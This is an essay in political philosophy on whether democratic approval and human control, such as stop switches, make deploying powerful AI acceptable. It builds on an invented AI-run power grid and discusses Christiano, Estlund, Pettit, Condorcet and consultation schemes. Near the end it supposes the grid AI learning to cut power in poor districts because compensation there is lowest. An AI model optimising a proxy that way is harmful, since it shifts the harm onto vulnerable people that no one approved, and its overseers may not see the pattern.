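# Do Democratic Governance and Human Control Make Powerful AI Acceptable?

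## What is being claimed when an AI system is called democratically governed or under control?

AI governance is the set of laws, institutions and company practices through which people decide who may build and use artificial intelligence (AI), and on what terms. Much of it concerns powerful AI, meaning systems whose failure or misuse could do severe harm on the scale of a society or of humanity. This includes a system that runs a country's electricity supply, but not a program that recommends films. The moral question usually becomes pressing at deployment, when a system is put to use outside testing. Deployment may be public, as when a company opens a chatbot to anyone with an account, or limited to one organisation, where outsiders never see it.

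People who want to deploy powerful AI commonly give two assurances. The first is that a democratic process approved the use, meaning that the people subject to the decision made it, or can hold those who did to account, through voting, law, courts and public debate. The second is that humans control the system, so that somebody can correct it or switch it off. The dispute is over whether these assurances make the use acceptable, meaning morally permissible, all things considered.

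OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which sets out the terms on which the company supplies models to the US military for classified work, appeals to both democracy and control. "We believe strongly in democracy," the company writes, adding that the only good path forward requires deep collaboration with the democratic process. On control, it promises that the models will run only in the cloud, behind safeguards that OpenAI operates, with security-cleared OpenAI staff "in the loop". It also says that it could end the contract if the government broke the terms. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was blunter about democracy in remarks reported by the trade outlet Capacity: "It should be the government making the key decisions about society."

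Opponents of the most ambitious AI projects also appeal to the public and to control. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) presents a statement organised by the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on extreme risks from technology. The signatories want to ban the development of superintelligence (AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks) until scientists widely agree that developers will do this safely and keep the result under control, and until the plan has "strong public buy-in". A company that arms a military with AI and a coalition that wants a prohibition can hardly be claiming the same thing when they both invoke the public and control.

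### Whose democracy, whose control

"Democratically governed" and "under control" are both loose phrases. *Democratising AI* (2023) distinguishes four meanings of democratisation: letting everyone use AI, letting everyone help develop it, sharing its profits widely, and letting the public govern it. Only public governance supports the assurance at issue. A company can widen access by making its chatbot free without giving the public any say in how it is governed, and a public that did govern AI might well choose to restrict access.

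Claims that a system is "under control" have a similar gap. Perceived control is the belief among operators, officials or the public that they can direct or stop the system, while effective control is the actual ability to do so when it matters. The claim is of little use unless it refers to effective control by somebody in particular. In OpenAI's agreement, OpenAI holds a good deal of the control through its staff and its filters. A bill before the US Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act of July 2026, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical capability to halt them, but it leaves open who may give the order. *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, from IT Brew, points out that once AI is built into a business's software, it is unclear whether the vendor or the customer's chief information officer decides when to shut it off. Hall, in *What even is an AI kill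 switch?*, reports that experts are weighing the same question for frontier AI as a whole. How good the control has to be is a separate question, with its own standards.

### A parliament, a power grid and a stop switch

The following invented case includes nearly everything a defender of these assurances would ask for. An elected parliament debates for a year, hears expert witnesses in public, and passes an act by a clear majority to let an AI system run the national power grid. Nobody bribed a member, and the courts have upheld the act. The system forecasts demand, tells power stations how much to generate and, in a shortage, picks the districts that lose supply. Engineers in the control room have a stop switch that disconnects the AI and returns the grid to manual operation. This is powerful AI, since a long national blackout would shut down hospitals and water pumps. The grid also shares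 lines with a neighbouring country, whose citizens had no vote.

There are four questions to ask about this grid, and people often answer one of them as if they had answered another.

One is whether the decision was legitimate, meaning that parliament had the right to make it for everyone else. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, divides the justification of power into what it is used for, how it is exercised, and who may hold it. Stone and Mittelstadt, who adopt this scheme in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024), illustrate the "who" question by asking why Magistrate Smith, and not Joe, is entitled to decide a defendant's bail conditions. The grid parliament does well on "who" and, on the facts as stipulated, on "how", but it may still have used its power for the wrong thing. Political philosophers mostly accept that legitimate power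 can be used wrongly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), John Rawls held that institutions can be legitimate but unjust, though never just but illegitimate, while Philip Pettit thinks both are possible.

The size of the risk is a separate question. It depends on how likely the system is to fail and how much damage a failure would do, and a vote is not evidence about either. A law that pays for inspectors may lower the risk, but only because of the inspections. Low risk does not give anyone authority, either. If the grid company had installed the same system in secret and it had run without a fault for ten years, that record would not have given the company the right to do so. Lazar argues that when somebody uses power for good ends but without authority, the individual affected may have no valid complaint, but the rest of the political community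 still does, because it was theirs to decide who exercises such power. In *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024), a lecture on the companies whose algorithms mediate between people online, he complains that these firms invariably settle questions of safety on their own and out of public view, which leaves open how power should be exercised and by whom, even where the aim is good.

The claim may also be about public acceptance, meaning whether people in fact go along with the system. Researchers on energy technology have long studied this question, but they use its terms inconsistently. Moesker, Pesch and Doorn (2024), in *Making sense of acceptance and acceptability*, found that ethicists tend to use "acceptance" for a state of affairs and "acceptability" for a moral judgement, whereas scholars of innovation often use "acceptability" for a customer's willingness to adopt a product. They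 also repeat a warning that people put up with many unwanted outcomes once a technology is in place. A survey taken five years after the AI took over the grid might therefore reflect a good deal of resignation.

Measuring acceptance can also leave out people who matter morally. In *Bridging the Gap between Social Acceptance and Ethical Acceptability*, Taebi (2016) uses the case of nuclear waste repositories that several countries would share to argue that a focus on acceptance can overlook ethical aspects of risks that cross borders and generations. The future people whom buried waste may harm cannot be surveyed, though the neighbours in the grid case could be.

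Public dislike is no more decisive than public acceptance. In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, Masley imagines a product that a quarter of people like, half hate and a quarter are indifferent to, and he thinks it obviously doesn't follow that the product should be banned. That seems right for a chatbot, which people who hate it can mostly avoid. The argument applies less well to a power grid, which nobody in the country can opt out of, and Masley himself says that citizens may demand unusual intervention where AI threatens to impose huge risks they never agreed to.

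Legitimacy and acceptance are especially easy to confuse because a tradition in sociology, going back to Max Weber, defines legitimacy as a belief held by the governed. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, uses this definition, which suits his aim of explaining why publics resist systems that work well. His answer is that "performance doesn't guarantee recognition". Under this definition, though, a parliament could acquire legitimacy through good publicity. The dispute about powerful AI requires the normative sense, in which a decision-maker either has the right to decide or lacks it, whatever people believe.

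This distinction separates the two documents from 2026. Altman's appeal to an elected government is an appeal to legitimacy, and such a government may lawfully sign a contract that most voters dislike. The Future of Life Institute's "public buy-in" is closer to acceptance. As evidence that it is missing, Hardin cites a poll in which 64% of Americans said that superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable, and only 5% supported the current state of unregulated development. Such a poll doesn't authorise anyone to act, but it does suggest that a government that approved the technology without scrutiny would be acting against its voters' wishes, which is a different complaint from saying that it had no right to act.

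The remaining question is moral permissibility, which is what all parties ultimately care about. The answer presumably depends on the other three questions, and perhaps on things they don't cover.

### The inference and its missing step

With these distinctions in hand, the reasoning that people find reassuring can be set out in steps:

1. A fair process approved the use of the system.
2. People can stop the system.
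3. Therefore, the use of the system is acceptable.

As it stands, the conclusion does not follow. Premise 1 is about legitimacy. Premise 2 is mainly about risk, since a switch that works limits the damage. The conclusion is about permissibility, which neither premise mentions. To make the argument valid one has to add something like:

B. If a fair process approved a use of AI, and people can stop the system, then that use is acceptable.

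People seldom state B, but almost all of the dispute is about whether it is true. Taken literally, B means that the two assurances are jointly *sufficient*, so nothing more is needed wherever both hold. (A bolder claim would be that one of them suffices alone.) A single counterexample could refute B. Suppose the grid act requires the AI to cut off an unpopular minority's districts first in every shortage. Parliament voted for the act, and the switch works, but the engineers leave it alone because the system is doing what the law requires. This use of the AI still looks wrong, even though both assurances hold.

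The defender can reply that no process is fair if it lets a majority do that. This is reasonable, but the more conditions he includes in "fair", the harder it becomes to show that any actual vote met them. If "fair" comes to mean "producing only acceptable results", premise 1 assumes the conclusion. The defender can strengthen premise 2 in the same way. "People can stop the system" is easy to establish if it means only that an off switch exists. The claim that people can stop the system before it does serious harm is far more reassuring, but it requires proof.

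A more modest claim is that the assurances are *necessary*: without approval, or without control, the use is unacceptable. Lazar holds roughly this view about approval. He argues that new relations of governing power must meet standards of procedural legitimacy and proper authority to be permissible, although he concedes that a good enough end could in theory override the objection and leave a moral residue. The statement on superintelligence also makes a necessity claim, since it sets conditions for lifting the ban but doesn't say that meeting them would make the technology acceptable. Taebi's slides in *Ethics of nuclear waste management*, from the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), say that social acceptance is necessary but not sufficient for good governance of risky technology. A necessity claim can show that a use is unacceptable, but not that it is acceptable.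 It would be grounds for objecting if the grid had no stop switch, but since the grid has one, the claim doesn't settle whether the use is acceptable. Necessity claims also face counterexamples. If an engineer turned on an unapproved system during a storm because nothing else would keep the hospitals lit, many people would excuse her.

The weakest claim is that the assurances *count for something*. Approval and control are each a reason in favour of the use, though other reasons may outweigh them. Hardly anyone but a categorical objector need deny this, but it settles very little until somebody says how much the reasons weigh and against what. It is also unclear whether approval should be weighed in this way. Lazar compares democratic authorisation to consent, and consent seems to work differently. If a neighbour has agreed to lend her car, her agreement is not weighed against the wrong of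 taking it, because taking it is no longer wrong. Whether a vote can do the same for people who voted against is a question for theories of democratic authority.

### Three verdicts on the grid

A defender can find the grid acceptable without believing that the system is harmless. He thinks that someone has to decide which risks a country runs, that an elected parliament has the best claim to do so, and that the decision can be reversed, either in the control room tonight or at the next election. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) expresses this general outlook when it describes democracy as a social technology for making consequential decisions about AI responsibly. Defenders disagree about what makes using the system permissible. Proceduralists hold that a fair decision carries moral authority because of how people made it. Instrumentalists value the vote only so far as it tends to produce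 wise decisions, and some would grant the right to exercise power to whoever uses it well. Others rely mainly on the ability to switch the system off, and hold that a use people can promptly halt needs much less justification.

The critic agrees that the vote was fair but still withholds her verdict. She wants to know how likely a national failure is, why the neighbouring country should share in it, and what happens after the system is shut down. A shutdown can disrupt critical services that rely on an AI model, as IT Brew notes, and engineers who have not balanced a grid by hand for three years may do it badly. Stopping a system also does not undo what it has already started. Gulf News' *AI’s kill switch* gives the example of an AI agent that has sent a payment instruction to another system. Halting the agent may not cancel the payment. An order to shut down a power station could be similarly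 impossible to recall. Some critics hold that a majority may not expose other people to grave risks without something closer to those people's own agreement, while others accept the vote but doubt that the control is real. Either kind of critic may be a conditional rejecter, someone whose opposition would end if stated conditions were met. For the grid, these conditions might be a full rehearsal of manual operation every winter, published failure rates and a treaty with the neighbours.

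A categorical objector would reject the grid system however much it was improved. If the grid company offered to pay for another two years of testing, that might persuade the critic but would not persuade her. She may hold, for instance, that a machine must never choose whose heating goes off in January. Masley unsympathetically describes people who seem to be of this kind. They say with great confidence that AI by definition cannot produce anything of value, and he suspects them of trying to shut everyone else out of the debate. The objector to the grid need not say anything like that. She can grant that the system prevents blackouts, that parliament had every right to vote as it did, and even that she ought to obey the act. She still thinks the use is wrong, for reasons that don't depend on whether the system is approved or controlled.

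## Why would a democratic decision make the use of powerful AI acceptable?

In approving the grid system, parliament settled the matter for people who had argued against it and lost. Any other way of deciding would have done the same to somebody. If the grid company had installed the AI on its own initiative, it would have decided for everyone connected to the lines, and a minister who banned the system by decree would have overruled those who wanted it. Since the dissenters have to live with somebody's decision, the defender of democratic approval asks who could be entitled to make it. In its strongest form his case runs as follows:

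1. Somebody will decide whether, and on what terms, people use powerful AI, and the decision will bind many who disagree with it and cannot opt out.
2. These people disagree in good faith about the risks and about the values at stake, and nobody can prove his answer to the rest.
3. In that situation a decision-maker is entitled to bind the dissenters only if the procedure treats them as equals, tends to reach sound decisions, and leaves them a share of control over whoever holds the power.
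4. A working democracy meets these conditions better than any available alternative, and the likeliest alternative is that a few companies decide.
5. So a democracy is entitled to authorise a use of powerful AI, unless the decision destroys what gave it that entitlement.
6. If those entitled to decide have authorised a use, the use is permissible.

Premise 3 contains most of the philosophy, and it combines ideas that philosophers usually present as rival theories. Premise 6 is the boldest, since a body can be entitled to decide and still decide badly. How much of premise 6 a defender can justify depends on which of the theories in premise 3 he relies on.

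### Equal say among people who disagree

The demand for equal treatment comes from the political philosopher Thomas Christiano, who in *The Constitution of Equality* derives both democracy and basic liberal rights from a principle of public equality: in making law, a society must treat people as equals in ways that they can see. Christiano (2011) outlines the argument in *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*, starting from justice, which he takes to mean advancing everyone's interests equally. People disagree about what this requires, and each of them has a fundamental interest in having her judgement respected when they do. A government that acted on the views of the wisest might get the right answer, but everyone else would see that their own judgement counted for less. When everyone has an equal vote, even the losing side can see that it has been treated equally.

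Suppose a company decides how safe its next model must be before release. Even if its staff sincerely weigh everybody's interests, a citizen who thinks the safety threshold is too low (or too high, because delay also leads to deaths) has no way to see that her judgement counted. On Christiano's view, the way the company made the decision is therefore unjust, even if the threshold turns out to be right.

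Christiano also offers a way to rule out the blackout law aimed at a minority without stretching the word "fair". He derives the limits of democratic authority from the principle that supports it. An assembly has authority because it visibly expresses equality, so it loses all of that authority when it knowingly violates the core of democratic or liberal rights. He imagines a legislature that bars one innocent citizen from voting in an election or two. If every democratic decision carried some weight, this one should outweigh so small a wrong, yet it seems plain that a court may strike the law down. An assembly that singles out a minority for blackouts plausibly loses its authority in the same way. But Christiano lists only three limits (democratic rights, liberal rights and an economic minimum), and he insists that the list cannot grow much without becoming too controversial for everyone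 to recognise. An assembly can therefore be badly mistaken about whether an AI system is safe and keep its authority, which is less than premise 6 requires.

The argument works best where people have roughly equal stakes. Christiano's clearest case is a "common world", in which nearly all of each person's fundamental interests are bound up with nearly all of everyone else's. A national grid comes close, apart from its effects on neighbouring countries. But if an AI system ends one profession while making everyone else's paperwork slightly cheaper, the stakes are unequal, and giving each citizen an equal vote seems less obviously fair. Christiano treats a common world as a sufficient condition for democratic decisions to be intrinsically just, not a necessary one, so the argument may survive in such cases, but its defenders would have to explain how.

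### Fair procedures that tend to decide well

If Parliament had decided about the grid by tossing a coin, no citizen would have had any influence over the result, so all would have had equal influence. If democracy were valuable only because it is fair, a coin toss would therefore be as good as a vote. Estlund (2008), in *Democratic Authority*, thinks this is impossible to accept. One could answer that a vote is better because it tends to pick what most people think best. But Estlund thinks people want a procedure to take account of citizens' views because they expect those views to be at least somewhat intelligent.

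Even if the quality of decisions matters, Estlund argues that expertise alone does not give anyone the right to make them for others. An AI company's researchers know more about their models than any member of parliament, but moving from knowing to ruling commits what he calls the expert/boss fallacy: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A surgeon's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent, not from her skill. Most people never consented to political power, so Estlund requires that its justification be acceptable from every "qualified" point of view, a category that excludes crazy and vicious outlooks but not merely mistaken ones. A company's claim that its staff are the wisest judges of AI risk would fail this test even if it were true, because reasonable people doubt it.

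Estlund compares democratic laws to jury verdicts. A proper verdict is binding even when it is wrong, so a jailer may not release a convict whom he privately believes innocent, and neighbours may not punish a defendant whom the jury acquitted. Verdicts would hardly be binding if juries decided at random, so the tendency of trials to get things right is part of the explanation. In Estlund's view, which he calls epistemic proceduralism, democratic laws bind in the same way, provided that the procedure does better than chance and better than any other procedure that all qualified points of view could accept. For example, he thinks he has to pay a tax that charges him more than is just if parliament passed it after proper debate.

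This helps the defender considerably, because a parliament could set the safety standard for the grid AI somewhat too low and still make a binding decision. Estlund holds that a legitimate state acts permissibly when it issues and enforces its commands. That covers the officials who enforce the grid act, but it doesn't establish that running an unsafe system is permissible too. Estlund also says there must be limits to how unjust a binding law can be, though he doesn't say where they lie. His overtaxed citizen can still live a decent life, whereas a law that leads to a lethal blackout may well exceed those limits.

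Estlund needs to explain why the law binds people who never agreed to it, and he proposes that refusing to agree is sometimes void. Suppose a friend who has often helped you asks you to work under her direction for an afternoon, clearing her garage. Estlund argues that if it would be wrong to refuse, you are under her direction even if you do. Likewise, he thinks everyone has a duty to help sustain a system of public justice, so refusing to commit to a decent one would be wrong. The citizen commits to the whole system rather than to each law, so he cannot make an exception for decisions about AI just because he dislikes them. He might be able to make one if he could show that the system does no better than chance on questions about AI. For example, a jury that is good at burglary trials could be very bad at assessing a rare failure in a new kind of machine.

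### What the Condorcet theorem requires of voters

The most optimistic account of voters' reliability is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785. Take 101 voters and a question with two answers, one of them correct: is the grid AI safe enough to run through the winter? Suppose that each voter has a 55% chance of being right and that they make up their minds independently. A majority takes at least 51 votes, so the chance that the majority is right is the sum, for every k from 51 to 101, of

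C(101, k) × 0.55^k × 0.45^(101 − k)

where C(101, k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of 101. The sum is about 84%, and with 1,001 voters it rises to about 99.9%. If each voter has only a 45% chance of being right, however, a majority of 101 gets it right about 16% of the time, and extra voters make things worse. The size of the advantage matters as well. Estlund's own illustration has 1,000 voters who are each right 51% of the time, and he calls the majority almost certain to be correct. The figure is in fact about 73%, and it takes some 10,000 such voters to reach 98%.

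Estlund doubts that we can assume voters do better than a coin flip. People's views are systematic, and if the system behind them is bad, they can be wrong all the time, as a racist electorate would be on questions of race. Judgements about AI risk seem vulnerable to the same problem. Voters who have mostly seen chatbots make amusing mistakes may underrate the danger, while voters raised on films about robot uprisings may overrate it, and severe failures are too rare to correct either group.

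Independence is just as doubtful. If each of the 101 voters follows one of five newspapers with about equal readership, and each newspaper independently has a 55% chance of being right, the majority is right only about 59% of the time, because there are effectively five voters. Public knowledge of AI risk may come from even fewer sources when developers hold most of the test results. The simple form of the theorem also assumes only two options, but parliament could switch the grid AI on now, wait for more tests, confine it to forecasting or abandon it.

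Steingrüber and Baum (2025) point out in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* that those who favour rule by experts can also use the theorem, by applying it to an electorate of experts. Eleven specialists who are each independently right 70% of the time reach a correct majority about 92% of the time, more often than the 101 citizens do. Steingrüber and Baum also see a tension in using the theorem to justify democracy, because it presupposes a correct answer, while people often turn to democracy because they are unsure whether questions of value have one. This seems less troubling when the question is whether a grid will fail than when it is whose power should be cut first.

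Estlund needs democratic decisions to be only modestly reliable. He bases that reliability on citizens thinking together, with protection for dissent and some counterweight to the influence of wealth, rather than on the theorem. On this account, the year of public hearings did more to make the grid act acceptable than the size of the electorate did.

### Freedom from unaccountable power

People who depend on a company's AI systems are at its mercy even if it decides wisely and gives everyone's interests equal weight. The republican tradition in political thought objects to this because it holds that freedom means nobody has the power to interfere with your basic choices at will. Pettit, in *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*, gives the example of a kind master's slave, who may do as he likes only for as long as the master allows it. A virtuous ruler is less likely to change his mind than a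 merely kind one, but he can still lapse or become corrupt. Pettit recalls that when Westminster withdrew the hated Stamp Act in 1766, it enraged the American colonists by asserting its full right to bind them. An AI company that drops an unpopular change after protests but keeps the right to make the next one is in much the same position as Westminster.

The philosopher Shannon Vallor made a similar argument to the US Senate in 2023. In testimony reprinted in P2P Foundation's *AI as a Subject of Democratic Governance*, she said that free peoples may not justifiably live under powers that shape their basic liberties and opportunities but over which they have no say. She limited this claim to AI that has such effects, and added that this power was increasingly concentrated in a few corporations. Her objection would still apply if the AI were safe, since, as she noted, borrowing from Rousseau,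 people can find tranquillity in dungeons too.

Pettit argues in *On the People's Terms* that state coercion need not be domination if the people subject to it control it and share that control equally. The test of equal control in a lecture handout from Colorado State University (2025) is that people who dislike a measure should have reason to think its passing was just tough luck. A citizen who campaigned against the grid AI, lost, and can campaign again next year may be able to think so. If the grid company had paid for the winning side's campaign, she would have reason to suspect something other than bad luck.

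Pettit briefly considers the idea of letting a robot rule because a machine without a will could not dominate anyone. He replies that no robot could keep the law up to date with people's changing interests. Even if one could, people would need a way to decide whether to install and keep it. Otherwise, later generations would be subject to the will of those who installed it. A vote to deploy powerful AI would therefore have to leave later voters able to withdraw it.

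Pettit's theory needs care when applied to companies, because it concerns states, whose citizens mostly cannot leave, whereas someone who dislikes a chatbot can close her account. Companies also operate under law. If legislators can change the rules that bind an AI developer, and courts enforce them, the developer cannot use its power entirely as it likes. The argument from freedom thus supports strong public control over AI companies more directly than it supports a vote on each use of AI. It also requires less of people who lose a vote than Estlund's view does. In Pettit's view, a legitimate state can demand only that citizens who oppose its laws do so within the system, through elections, courts, protest or civil disobedience. An objector to the grid AI could break the law openly and accept the punishment without denying that parliament had the right to decide.

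### When does an AI system coerce people?

According to a related argument, AI systems coerce people, and only democracy can make that coercion legitimate. Steingrüber and Baum examine it as a reason for letting the public, rather than ethics experts, choose the norms that AI systems follow. They think a defender of the argument must show four things.

He must show that the norms built into an AI can coerce its users. The coercer would be whoever chose the norms, acting through the machine, much as an abusive partner can coerce someone through her bank account. Suppose a shopping assistant refuses to buy meat. Its owner is coerced if it has become the only practical way to shop, but if she can use another assistant or walk to the butcher, she is no more coerced than a customer in a vegan supermarket. So the claim is true only of some systems. The grid AI is clearly one of them, because a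 household that loses power cannot switch to another grid.

He must also show that the coercion would be unjustified without a democratic mandate. He wants to say that nobody knows the right norms well enough to impose them, but he also claims to know that coercion is wrong unless someone can justify it. Steingrüber and Baum call this a tension but not a contradiction, because people can be surer of some moral claims than of others. Rules for acting under moral uncertainty pose a harder problem. One such rule, "maximise expected choiceworthiness", weights each moral view by its probability. Suppose a designer gives a 30% chance to the view that buying meat is seriously wrong (−10) and a 70% chance to the view that refusing the customer is mildly wrong (−2). Compliance scores 0.3 × −10 = −3 and refusal scores 0.7 × −2 = −1.4, so the assistant should refuse. If this is a good enough reason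 to overrule the customer, no vote is necessary. The defender can answer that it is the wrong kind of reason to give someone who shares neither the probabilities nor the scores. This seems the stronger position, though it relies on something like Estlund's requirement of acceptability.

The defender's hardest task is to show that democracy would supply the missing justification. Any voting procedure contains moral assumptions, such as the equality of voters, which some of those affected may reasonably reject, and justifying these assumptions by a vote would be circular. Christiano would say that people can recognise equal votes as equal treatment even when they agree on little else, but this reply relies on moral theory rather than the result of a procedure. Steingrüber and Baum also worry that norms acceptable to everyone would have too little content to regulate an AI system, and that whatever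 officials added would again be coercive.

Finally, the defender must show that experts could not prevent illegitimate coercion by other means. For shopping assistants they probably could, by ensuring that people can always choose among several systems with different norms. Steingrüber and Baum therefore favour mixed arrangements, in which experts and the public both contribute and institutions guard against monopoly. But several competing systems cannot all run one power grid, so people lack this choice where AI is hardest to avoid. The coercion argument is strongest there, provided that the defender can answer the objections about procedure.

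### From consultation to binding power

These arguments concern decisions that people actually control, but much of what is called democratic AI is only advisory. *Democratic AI is Possible* offers a scale for distinguishing the two. The scale, modelled on the levels of automation for self-driving cars, measures how much power an authority, such as a company or a regulator, has handed to a democratic process. In the processes the paper describes, a representative group, usually chosen by lot, considers a defined question and reaches a decision.

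| Level | What the democratic process does | Example: rules on how AI may persuade people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | The authority writes the rules alone |
| 1 | Informs | The group makes recommendations, which the authority interprets as it likes |
| 2 | Specifies | The group writes rules that apply unless the authority amends or vetoes them in a way fixed beforehand |
| 3 | Binds | The rules apply, and the authority cannot veto them if they are feasible |
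| 4 | Starts automatically | A set condition, such as plans to deploy a new model, triggers a binding process |
| 5 | Governs itself | Democratic bodies also decide when and how to hold such processes |

*Democratic AI is Possible* gives low ratings to the best-known company experiments. In Collective Constitutional AI (2023), the developer Anthropic had a roughly representative sample of Americans propose and rate principles for a chatbot. The company removed duplicates, adapted the wording slightly and trained a research model on the result. It later used one of the clauses in training a model that it deployed. The paper rates this experiment at level 1. It could have reached level 2 with fixed criteria for accepting or rejecting the public's principles, and level 3 with a binding promise to adopt them. Meta's Community Forums on AI are also at level 1. The company's Oversight Board is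 at level 4 because it makes binding decisions about individual posts, but its policy advice is not binding and Meta did not design it to represent the public. Abiri adds that court-like procedures of this kind can justify how a platform moderates speech, but not why it holds such power.

Consultation may still improve decisions, since a company can learn things from a thousand citizens that its staff would have missed. It does much less for equality or freedom. The company still makes the decision, so the people consulted have no equal say in it, and the company can take back any control it gives them. Even a level 3 process may rest on a promise that the next chief executive could withdraw, as with Pettit's kind master. *Democratic AI is Possible* therefore asks whether an authority can bind itself, legally and technically, as well as whether it has promised to.

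Giving a democratic process more power is not always better, because it can commit an authority to a decision made by uninformed or unrepresentative people. *Democratic AI is Possible* argues that the case for handing over power is strongest when a decision harms third parties, those affected cannot easily opt out, and the effects are large enough to justify the expense of the process. Its examples include the safety thresholds for releasing more capable models and the behaviour of AI that helps run large-scale utilities. It answers the objection that governments should simply regulate by arguing that companies have more direct knowledge of the facts and can move faster. This supports having democratic processes inside companies as well, but a company would find it harder to revoke a law than its own process.

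*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) approaches this question through social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. It represents an AI system as a function f(X, P₁, …, Pₙ) = Y, where X is a request, each P is what one affected person or group wants from the system, and Y is what the system does. If the system ignores everyone's wishes, this reduces to f(X) = Y, which Bachmann and colleagues regard as perhaps more extreme than dictatorship, since a dictatorial voting rule at least follows one voter. Such a system still passes a standard test of equality because it disregards everyone alike, so the test has to be combined with others, for example that nobody does worse by stating a preference than by staying silent.

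They also identify when the public could have a say, from authorising a use, to choosing data and training goals, to deciding whether to deploy. The simplest form of authorisation is a yes-or-no vote at the outset, but the public could instead decide which measurements matter and what binding thresholds the finished system must meet. Bachmann and colleagues suggest setting the thresholds with medians, which limit the effect of extreme or tactical answers. If five groups would tolerate 1, 2, 3, 4 and 40 hours of AI-caused blackout a year, the median is 3 hours and the average is 10. If the last group exaggerates and says 400, the average rises to 82 but the median stays at 3.

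Each new use of a general-purpose system would need its own authorisation, so approval for the grid would not cover the water supply. Test results can be ambiguous, and Bachmann and colleagues think deciding whether a system has met its thresholds may take another explicit collective decision. Under a grid act drafted on this plan, the company would have to build the system, publish its failure rate, and wait for a body answerable to parliament to find that the rate was low enough before it could switch the system on.

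## What does a democratic decision leave unsettled?

Parliament's vote for the grid act did not make the AI less likely to fail, so a critic can accept the result and still ask whether the system is safe. The defender's best reply is that other parts of the democratic process, beyond the vote, can lower the risk. An opposition party gains by finding faults the government would rather not mention, journalists can publish them, and a minister who ignored a warning can lose her seat. The best-known evidence for this concerns famine. Porter and Gibbons (2024), in *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*, acknowledge that today's democracies are less prone to famine than other states, and cite the economist Amartya Sen, who argued that free elections and a free press give rulers a reason to act in time.

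Porter and Gibbons doubt that this record carries over to the gravest risks. They say many scholars credit liberal institutions rather than democratic ones for the peace and prosperity of democracies. This does little to weaken the defender's case, because he counts courts and public debate as part of democratic governance. Their more serious doubt draws on research by Stefan Wurster suggesting that any advantage democracies have on climate change is limited to problems that are confined to one area and technically easy to solve. Famine builds up over months, and anyone can recognise hunger, but the first visible sign of a fault in the grid AI may be a blackout. Scrutiny therefore helps most where a system fails in small ways before it fails in large ones, and where outsiders learn about the small failures. A grid act that makes the company publish every near miss gives the opposition far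 more evidence of faults than one that treats near misses as trade secrets, even if the same majority passed both.

### People outside the electorate

A failure of the grid would also black out towns across the border, whose residents had no vote. Children, who will live with the system longest, and people not yet born had no vote either. Many supporters of democracy would call this a flaw in the vote itself, because they accept the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. The principle explains what is wrong when one town votes to empty its sewage into the next town's river, and it seems to apply to powerful AI, whose failures can also cross borders.

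The principle is hard to apply, however, because whom a decision affects depends on what people decide. If parliament rejects the AI, the neighbours face no new risk, so nobody can tell whether they belong in the electorate until the electorate has voted. The obvious fix is to include everyone whom any of the options might affect. That group is small for a bus timetable, but for an AI system that could harm humanity it is everyone alive, so no national parliament could authorise the system on its own. Some people would welcome that result, but the same reasoning would stop a parliament from setting its own trade policy.

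Equal votes also look odd when the stakes are unequal. A family across the border might lose power for ten minutes, while a family in the capital loses it for a week. Votes could be weighted by each person's stake, but then somebody would have to decide who may vote on the weights. Being affected also doesn't always entitle a person to a say. A baker loses customers when a rival opens next door, yet few people think the rival needed his permission. A narrower principle would give a vote only to people whom the law binds. This would deny the baker a say, but it would also exclude the grid's neighbours, who seemed to have the strongest complaint, because the act doesn't order them to do anything.

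Future people raise a further problem, because someone has to speak for them and there may be a great many of them. In *Democratising Risk*, a critique of how researchers study threats to human survival, Cremer and Kemp (2021) cite a low estimate of 10^16 people if humanity never leaves Earth, and another, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, of 10^58 if happy computer simulations count. If each of them had a vote, the eight billion people now alive would have almost no influence, and the real power would belong to whoever claimed to know what future people wanted. Porter and Gibbons protect future people without letting anyone vote on their behalf. They treat the duty to them as one between generations, each of which should follow principles it would want earlier generations to have followed.

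The defender can extend this argument to outsiders generally. Parliament can let the neighbouring country's regulator inspect the grid and accept liability for damage abroad. It can also write duties to future generations into the constitution and appoint an ombudsman to enforce them, two reforms that Porter and Gibbons discuss. Besides, a company acting alone would not have asked the neighbours either. These are good points, but in making them the defender concedes that the vote settled the matter only among citizens. What the state owes outsiders depends on how much risk it may impose on people who never agreed to it.

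### Wrongs that no majority voted for

A minority within the electorate can lose every vote, and the fear of majority tyranny is that the majority will use fair elections to harm it. Constitutional democracies already limit this. Porter and Gibbons report that Rawls assumed a just constitution would contain a bill of rights, and that he allowed for judicial review and for rules that require more than a bare majority. Christiano argues that an assembly loses its authority when it knowingly violates basic rights. Together, these protections and Christiano's argument are enough to reject an act that orders blackouts for an unpopular district.

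Courts are less effective against a wrong that nobody ordered. Suppose an AI that runs the power grid learns to cut power where the company pays the least compensation, which is in poor districts, because residents there seldom claim it. The minority who live in those districts will lose power more often, though no member of parliament voted for that. A court can read a law and strike it down, but to find this pattern it would need the system's records and someone who could interpret them.

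American judges met this difficulty in *State v. Loomis* (2016). The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed sentencing judges to use COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, but imposed restrictions, including compulsory warnings to judges about the program's limitations. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) recalls that an investigation found large racial disparities in the program's predictions, that its developer claimed its workings as a trade secret, and that the court could not compel disclosure. He thinks the warnings acknowledged the problem without solving it. COMPAS is a simple statistical model, so the obstacle to examining it was legal. A legislature could have removed that obstacle by refusing to buy any program whose workings the courts may not examine.

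### Can voters take the decision back?

Much of the case for democratic authority, especially Pettit's version, relies on voters' power to reverse what earlier voters decided. Yet democracies do make irreversible decisions, such as flooding a valley for a reservoir. The villagers can't get their houses back, but voters who regret the reservoir can still reject the next one. The objection to some uses of AI is that they might weaken voters' control over decisions of every kind.

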